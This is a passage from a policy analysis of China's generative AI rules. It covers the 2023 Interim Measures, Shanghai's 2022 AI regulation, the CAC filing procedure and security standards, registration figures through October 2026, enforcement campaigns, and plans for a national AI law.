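The third explanation is the economy. Zhang describes a slump in 2023, with youth unemployment above 20% in June. The slump followed a campaign against technology companies between 2020 and 2022 that cut their market value by more than a trillion dollars. Friendlier rules on AI could help restore investors' confidence. A later Carnegie Endowment paper (2025) places the rules in a "Catch-Up Era" from 2022 to early 2025, when the leadership loosened restrictions to boost growth. MERICS puts more emphasis on competition with the United States and the loss of access to advanced chips.

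The official questions and answers offer some direct support for the view that a wish for growth drove the changes. The first reason given in them for the rules is the Politburo's instruction on general-purpose AI, which also called for an environment that favours innovation. The Politburo met on 28 April 2023, 17 days after the CAC published its draft and 25 days before it adopted the final version. The instruction would have given the CAC good reason to reconsider the strict rules it had just proposed. But a wish for growth explains only the direction of the changes, while the companies' complaints explain why the regulators deleted the three-month deadline and kept the duty to label images.

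All three explanations probably played a part. The legal scholar Zhang Linghan, whom Angela Zhang quotes, made the political argument the day after publication, saying that failing to develop AI was itself the biggest threat to national security. On that view, the regulators could loosen the rules without giving up any security.

### The licence that did not appear

On 11 July the Financial Times reported a licensing plan that China Economic Review summarised as tighter than the April draft. According to that summary, the draft would have given companies ten working days after launch to register a product. This understated the draft's requirements, which already included a security assessment before launch. The ten-day period comes from the rule on recommendation algorithms and applies only to the filing.

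The Interim Measures create no general licensing requirement. Article 23 requires providers to obtain a licence where laws or administrative regulations call for one, and Duan and colleagues note that none did so for generative AI as such. A ministry could not have created a licence through the Measures anyway, because China's Administrative Licensing Law does not let departmental rules establish licences. The final text covers fewer services than the draft and drops the wording that required companies to submit a security assessment to the CAC before launch. It requires only that they carry one out "in accordance with relevant state provisions".

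That phrase leaves a lot unspecified, including whether officials have to approve the result. Zhang calls the assessment a licensing requirement and describes China as the only country to have one for such services. TechNode (2023), also summarising the Financial Times, adds that Baidu and Alibaba had stayed in touch with regulators for months before launching their chatbots. The Financial Times's sources may have been describing how the CAC planned to run the system, an approach the published text neither required nor ruled out.

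### Vague duties and official discretion

The Interim Measures pleasantly surprised many readers in July 2023. *China's First AI Content Rules Are More Supportive Than Expected* (Liu, Qian and Ning, 2023) reported that the industry welcomed the text, and *China just gave the world a blueprint for reining in generative A.I* (Confino, 2023) presented it as a model for other countries. The news agency AFP was less enthusiastic, calling the rules a watered-down version of the draft that kept firm censorship (*China's new rules on AI-generated content*, The Star, 2023).

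The main criticism is that the rules leave too much to officials. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) warned in May that the draft's vague language would give regulators "substantial leverage" over technology companies, and much of that language survived in the final version. A company cannot tell from the text which measures are "effective", when a service can mobilise society, or what damages the country's image. Luo and colleagues suspect that some of the vagueness is deliberate. The softer duties on accuracy may have added to it, because the draft's "true and accurate" standard was clear, though impossible to meet.

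Content control makes this worse, since a company that has to guess what is politically unacceptable will usually censor more than it needs to. The Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, argues that China treats control of information as a core requirement in the design of AI models. In an opinion column, *What will happen when China's strict online censorship comes up against AI-generated content*, Zhou (2023) expects a generation of Chinese AI products raised like "zoo babies", which would harm innovation in the long run.

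Zhang replies that vague rules also let officials be lenient, and were meant to in 2023. Chinese agencies follow signals from the leadership, so when a final text drops strict clauses from a draft, both agencies and companies understand that enforcement should be lenient. Zhang cites as precedent the offshore structure that Chinese internet companies used for two decades to raise foreign money despite limits on foreign investment. The government never clearly allowed it. A 2015 draft law would have tightened control, but the final 2019 law left the subject out, and investors correctly took the omission as permission.

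Two Chinese scholars defend the rules on similar grounds in *Providing China's Solution to Generative AI Governance* (Gong, 2023). Yin Ximing of the Beijing Institute of Technology argues that a registration system lets companies innovate while the law catches up, and Liang Zheng of Tsinghua University sees it as a more flexible way to handle unpredictable technology. Li Aijun of the China University of Political Science and Law goes further and likens Article 14 to a "safe harbour" under which a provider that removes illegal content and corrects its model would escape liability. Article 14 lists what a provider must do but does not say that compliance removes liability, so a company relying on Li's reading would need the regulator to share it.

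Both sides agree that officials have wide discretion but disagree about how they will use it. Zhang's argument is persuasive for 2023, when the economy was weak and the leadership wanted AI companies to grow. But companies can't rely on it if the leadership changes its mind, as it did in 2020, when regulators cracked down on internet companies they had treated leniently for years. Zhang accepts that the promise is weak, partly because the rules are only interim.

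## Shanghai's AI regulation and the application of the national rules since 2023

Zhang's defence of the Interim Measures relies on officials choosing to be lenient. Shanghai had written some leniency into law ten months before the CAC published the Measures. The standing committee of the city's people's congress passed the Shanghai Regulation on 22 September 2022, and it took effect on 1 October, two months before ChatGPT came out.

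Wang Ying (2022), in *Shanghai heads for AI high ground*, called Shanghai's AI regulation the first of its kind at provincial or municipality level. Shenzhen, a city in Guangdong province, had already adopted its own on 30 August, according to *Regulations for the Promotion of the Artificial Intelligence Industry in Shenzhen* (2022), a translation by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), an American research centre. Wang's description can still hold because Shanghai, unlike Shenzhen, ranks as a province.

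### A regulation for an industry

Article 2 of the official English text of the Shanghai Municipal People's Congress' *Regulations of Shanghai Municipality on Promoting the Development of the Artificial Intelligence* (2022) defines AI broadly, as the theories, methods, technologies and systems that use computers to simulate and extend human intelligence, perceive their surroundings, and acquire and apply knowledge. This definition includes robots, driverless cars and medical devices as well as chatbots. The regulations have no separate section on generative AI, though Article 55 encourages companies to use AI to "expand ways of content generation" online.

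Only seven of the 72 articles are in the chapter on governance and security. Most of the others concern what the city should do for the industry. Under Article 13, officials must write procedures for sharing public computing power, may grant extra capacity as a reward, and must make sure small and medium-sized companies can easily get computing power. Article 18 calls for a regularly updated list of public data that companies can apply to use, alone or jointly. Companies can also trade data products through the Shanghai Data Exchange. Other articles provide for subsidised loans, investment funds, help with land, and household registration for skilled staff.

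These promises are more specific than the support in Articles 5 and 6 of the Interim Measures because many name the department responsible, but they set no amounts. Article 11 of the Shanghai regulation also names WAIC as a platform for international cooperation on developing and governing AI, so city law already mentioned the conference before its 2023 edition.

### High risk, low risk and minor offences

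Article 64 requires the city to promote the AI industry and ensure its security together, and Article 3 of the Interim Measures later set a similar requirement for the state. Article 65 divides products and services by risk. High-risk ones go on a list and must pass a compliance review of whether they are necessary, legitimate and controllable. For medium- and low-risk ones, the city uses "pre-disclosure and post-control", which seems to mean that a company discloses certain facts before launch and officials intervene afterwards if something goes wrong.

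The article goes further than the Interim Measures, which call for graded supervision but describe no grades. However, it does not define high risk, and it leaves the procedures to the municipal government. A company making software to screen job applicants, for instance, could not tell from the text whether its product was high risk. Article 69 would at least forbid an employer from using that software to set discriminatory conditions.

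Article 65 also commits the city to "explore" sandboxes, in which a regulator lets companies try a product under supervision and with some rules relaxed. It lets departments list minor offences that they will not punish, to which officials would respond with criticism, guidance or a meeting. Weng, a lawyer at the Shanghai firm Wintell & Co, defended this tolerance in Asia News Network's *Shanghai regulation to help boost AI*, arguing that research involves constantly making mistakes. The argument is stronger for laboratory research than for products already on sale, where customers bear some of the harm from mistakes.

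Article 66 requires the city to set up an expert committee on AI ethics. Its jobs include writing ethical guidelines, assessing risks in areas such as health and public safety, and advising companies and government departments. The committee has no power to stop a product. The article sets no deadline for creating the committee, and it is unclear whether the city ever did so.

The two texts differ most in what they ask of companies:

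| | Shanghai Regulation | Interim Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Lead body | The city's economy and informatization department (Art. 6) | The CAC |
| Subject | The whole AI sector (Art. 2) | Generative AI services for the public (Art. 2) |
| Banned conduct | Endangering state security, violating privacy, discrimination, algorithmic price discrimination and other illegal acts (Art. 67) | A detailed list of banned content (Art. 4) |
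| Disclosure of algorithms | Companies are "encouraged" to submit evaluations of models that affect the public interest (Art. 16) | Assessment and filing are compulsory for services that could sway opinion or mobilise people (Art. 17) |
| Penalties | None of its own; possible leniency for minor offences (Art. 65) | Warnings, corrections and suspension, plus penalties under other laws (Art. 21) |

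Under Article 16, the city is also to explore a filing system for algorithm models that companies have had tested. So Shanghai was considering the same tool as the CAC, but as a service to the industry, because the article lists it with measures to protect models and help companies trade them.

### What a city can waive

Shanghai can give away its own money, data and computing time, and it can refrain from adding rules. It can't release a company from a duty under a national law or administrative regulation, because a local regulation that contradicts either is invalid. Online content is the CAC's subject, and Article 6 of the Shanghai Regulation leaves it to the city's internet office, which applies the national rules.

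The list of unpunished offences is therefore narrower than it sounds. China's Administrative Penalty Law already exempts a minor violation from punishment if the offender corrects it promptly and it causes no harm. Officials may also spare a first offender who did little harm and promptly corrected the violation. Shanghai can specify which AI offences count as minor, which is useful to companies' lawyers, but it can't extend the exemption to serious ones. If a company left its filing number off an app and added it the next day, officials could reasonably talk to the company instead of punishing it. They would have much less discretion if the company had never filed, or if its chatbot had leaked customers' medical records.

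Pudong, a large district in the east of the city, is a partial exception. Since 2021 the national legislature has allowed Shanghai's people's congress to pass special regulations for Pudong that depart from national laws. Article 50 of the Shanghai Regulation designates the district for trials in fields such as driverless vehicles, medical devices and drones. But the Shanghai Regulation is an ordinary local regulation and does not exempt anyone in Pudong from the rules on content.

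### How a provider files a service

Article 17 of the Interim Measures mentions a security assessment and an algorithm filing. In practice the authorities have built a further procedure on top of these, in which they examine the generative AI service itself. It works roughly as follows:

1. The provider works out which procedure applies. A service with its own model needs a *filing* with the CAC. An app that directly calls a model someone else has already filed needs only a *registration* with the local internet office.
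2. The provider tests the model against the national security standard and writes up the results.
3. It applies through its local internet office, as Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) explains. The papers include the security assessment, the service agreement, the rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions.
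4. The local office checks the papers, tries out the service and passes the application to the CAC.
5. The CAC carries out its own review. If it is satisfied, it gives the service a number and adds it to a public list.
6. The provider shows the model's name and number in a prominent place or on the product's details page.

Shanghai's internet office handles the local steps for companies in the city and completes registrations itself. It also announces new filings on its WeChat account. 东方财富网 relayed one of these announcements on 11 November 2026 in *上海市新增6款已完成备案的生成式人工智能服务* (2026).

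The time that filing takes suggests a real examination, although the word implies that a company simply hands in documents. According to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026), Beijing officials presented an average of two months as an improvement, which they had achieved partly by giving companies one-to-one guidance. A provider that must wait two months for a filing number before launch is in much the same position as one waiting for a licence, as Zhang argued.

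### The security standard and the labelling rules

Assessors use *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, which China's cybersecurity standards committee issued in February 2024. A national standard based on it took effect on 1 November 2025. The 2024 version lists 31 risks in five groups: content that violates the core socialist values, discrimination, commercial violations, infringement of other people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive uses such as medicine.

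"Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service" sets numerical thresholds for some of the vague duties in the Interim Measures. The provider must check at least 4,000 items of training data by hand and find at least 96% of them acceptable. It must also test the model with questions, and at least 90% of a sample of 1,000 answers must pass. The model should refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse.

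The model also can't refuse more than 5% of a second set of questions, which it ought to answer. These must cover subjects such as China's political system, history and ethnic groups, so a company can't pass with a chatbot that avoids every question about China. This weakens the argument that companies will censor far more than they need to, but only somewhat, because providers write their own question banks and can choose easy questions. The limit also makes compliance harder, because the model has to give politically acceptable answers to questions it could more safely refuse.

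In March 2025 the CAC and three other bodies issued measures on labelling AI-generated content, which took effect on 1 September. They require a label that people can see or hear, such as a line of text on a video, and a hidden one in the file's metadata. Platforms that distribute content must check for the hidden label and warn users when they find it. The deep synthesis rule had placed most of the burden on the company whose tool made the content, and a label often disappeared once someone reposted a picture elsewhere. The new measures are meant to fix this, but removing the metadata can still make detection difficult.

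Beijing's internet office connects these rules to filing by telling providers, in a single sentence of its notices, to display their filing number and label their output (京报网, *北京新增6款已完成备案的生成式人工智能服务*, 2026).

### How many services have filed

The CAC has published running totals since April 2024. The table combines figures from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), Digital Policy Alert, 第一财经's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) and the CAC's own *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The totals for the end of 2024 and February 2026 come from adding or subtracting the reported changes.

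| Date | Filed with the CAC | Registered with local offices |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| 31 December 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 28 February 2026 | 796 | 481 |
| 31 August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

Providers completed 497 filings in the first ten months of 2026, compared with 446 in all of 2025. Registrations grew faster, and outnumbered filings by 224 to 133 in September and October. More companies were building on models that the CAC had already examined, which costs them less and leaves local offices with more of the work.

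Shanghai had 213 filed services by 11 November 2026, according to 财联社's *上海：新增6款已完成备案的生成式人工智能服务* (2026). This was about 17% of the national total. Guangdong had 230 on the same day, according to 第一财经's *广东省新增3款已完成备案的生成式人工智能服务* (2026), and Beijing had 325 two weeks earlier. Shanghai had a larger share of registrations. 第一财经's *上海市新增12款已完成登记的生成式人工智能服务* (2026) reported 236 by 17 September, nearly a third of the 731 registered nationwide at the end of August. The city may have many companies that build apps on other people's models, or its internet office may be unusually thorough about registering them. There is little basis for crediting the Shanghai Regulation, because Beijing leads on filings.

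These totals suggest that the system has not stifled the industry. They are a poor measure of how strict the system is, because the published figures cover only services that succeeded. A much better measure would be the number of companies that failed, gave up or launched a weaker product to get through.

The scope has also widened. The CAC's latest total includes three services that run on the phone itself and one that imitates a human companion. On 10 April 2026, the CAC and four other departments announced separate interim measures for companion services, described in GMT8 Press' *State Internet Information Office and four other departments* (2026). The measures, which came into force in July, require security controls from launch to closure and bar providers from passing users' conversations to third parties.

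### Enforcement

In July 2026 the CAC announced results from the first phase of a campaign against abuses of AI. Officials had dealt with more than 14,000 AI products that broke the rules and removed over six million illegal items, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly bulletin from the law firm Merits & Tree. At the end of August the two official lists together held only 1,843 services, so most of the 14,000 had probably never filed or registered.

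"Dealt with" could mean anything from a warning to removal from an app store. The totals also combine different kinds of abuse, so it is unclear how many products broke the Interim Measures and how many broke older laws against fraud or pornography. Still, the scale of the campaign qualifies Zhang's account of lenient enforcement, which was based on the events of 2023. Officials seem to have been accommodating towards companies that filed, and much less so towards the thousands of small products outside the filing system.

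### The national AI law

The State Council's legislative plan of May 2023 listed preparation of a draft AI law, as did its 2024 plan. The 2025 plan did not name the draft and referred more generally to legislation for the "healthy development" of AI. The government gave no reason for the change. A general law would have had to set rules for a technology that was changing every few months, while the CAC could issue narrower measures as problems arose.

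Scholars began drafting AI laws without waiting for the government. In August 2023 a team led by Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences published a model law that proposed a national AI office and a "negative list" of risky activities. Companies would need a permit for activities on the list and would only have to file for everything else. Shanghai had already told its departments to explore a negative list in Article 9 of its regulation. Zhou's team later revised the model law, and Zhang Linghan and other scholars published a separate draft in March 2024. None of these texts had official standing. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) links to coverage of another proposal, from Zhejiang University, in October 2026.

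Meanwhile, the ministries have issued rules on AI ethics, which Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* traces back to 2022 and 2023. Institutions review their own research, and outside experts check high-risk projects, including systems that can mobilise public opinion or make highly autonomous decisions. The authorities also tie ethical compliance to algorithm filing and security assessment. The 2026 measures on AI ethics review build on this system, which makes expert review compulsory for high-risk work. The committee in Shanghai's Article 66, by contrast, was only to assess risks and give advice.

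Officials again showed interest in a general AI law in 2026. The justice minister, He Rong, promised in March to speed up research on AI legislation. On 7 July Wang Ruomeng, a deputy department head at the national planning agency, told a Shanghai government press conference that legislation would move faster, according to National Business Daily's *国家发展改革委披露人工智能产业"十五五"五大工作思路* (2026). On 31 July the agency's spokesman, Jiang Yi, referred specifically to an "AI law", according to TMTPost's *发改委：将加快人工智能法的立法进程* (2026).

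Wang went furthest on 3 November, promising faster work on "basic and comprehensive" AI legislation, further laws on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses, and safety standards for the whole life of an AI system. Ifeng's openly admiring *中国给AI装上"安全阀"* (2026) adds that companies would get transition periods and industry-specific sandboxes, and would have to disclose risks, incidents and vulnerabilities. Shanghai had agreed to explore sandboxes in 2022. The duty to disclose vulnerabilities goes beyond the Interim Measures, whose reporting duties concern illegal content and illegal use.

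A bill would still have to go through the national legislature, and neither Caixin nor ifeng reported a date for one. Caixin noted the next day that China had no national law devoted to AI.
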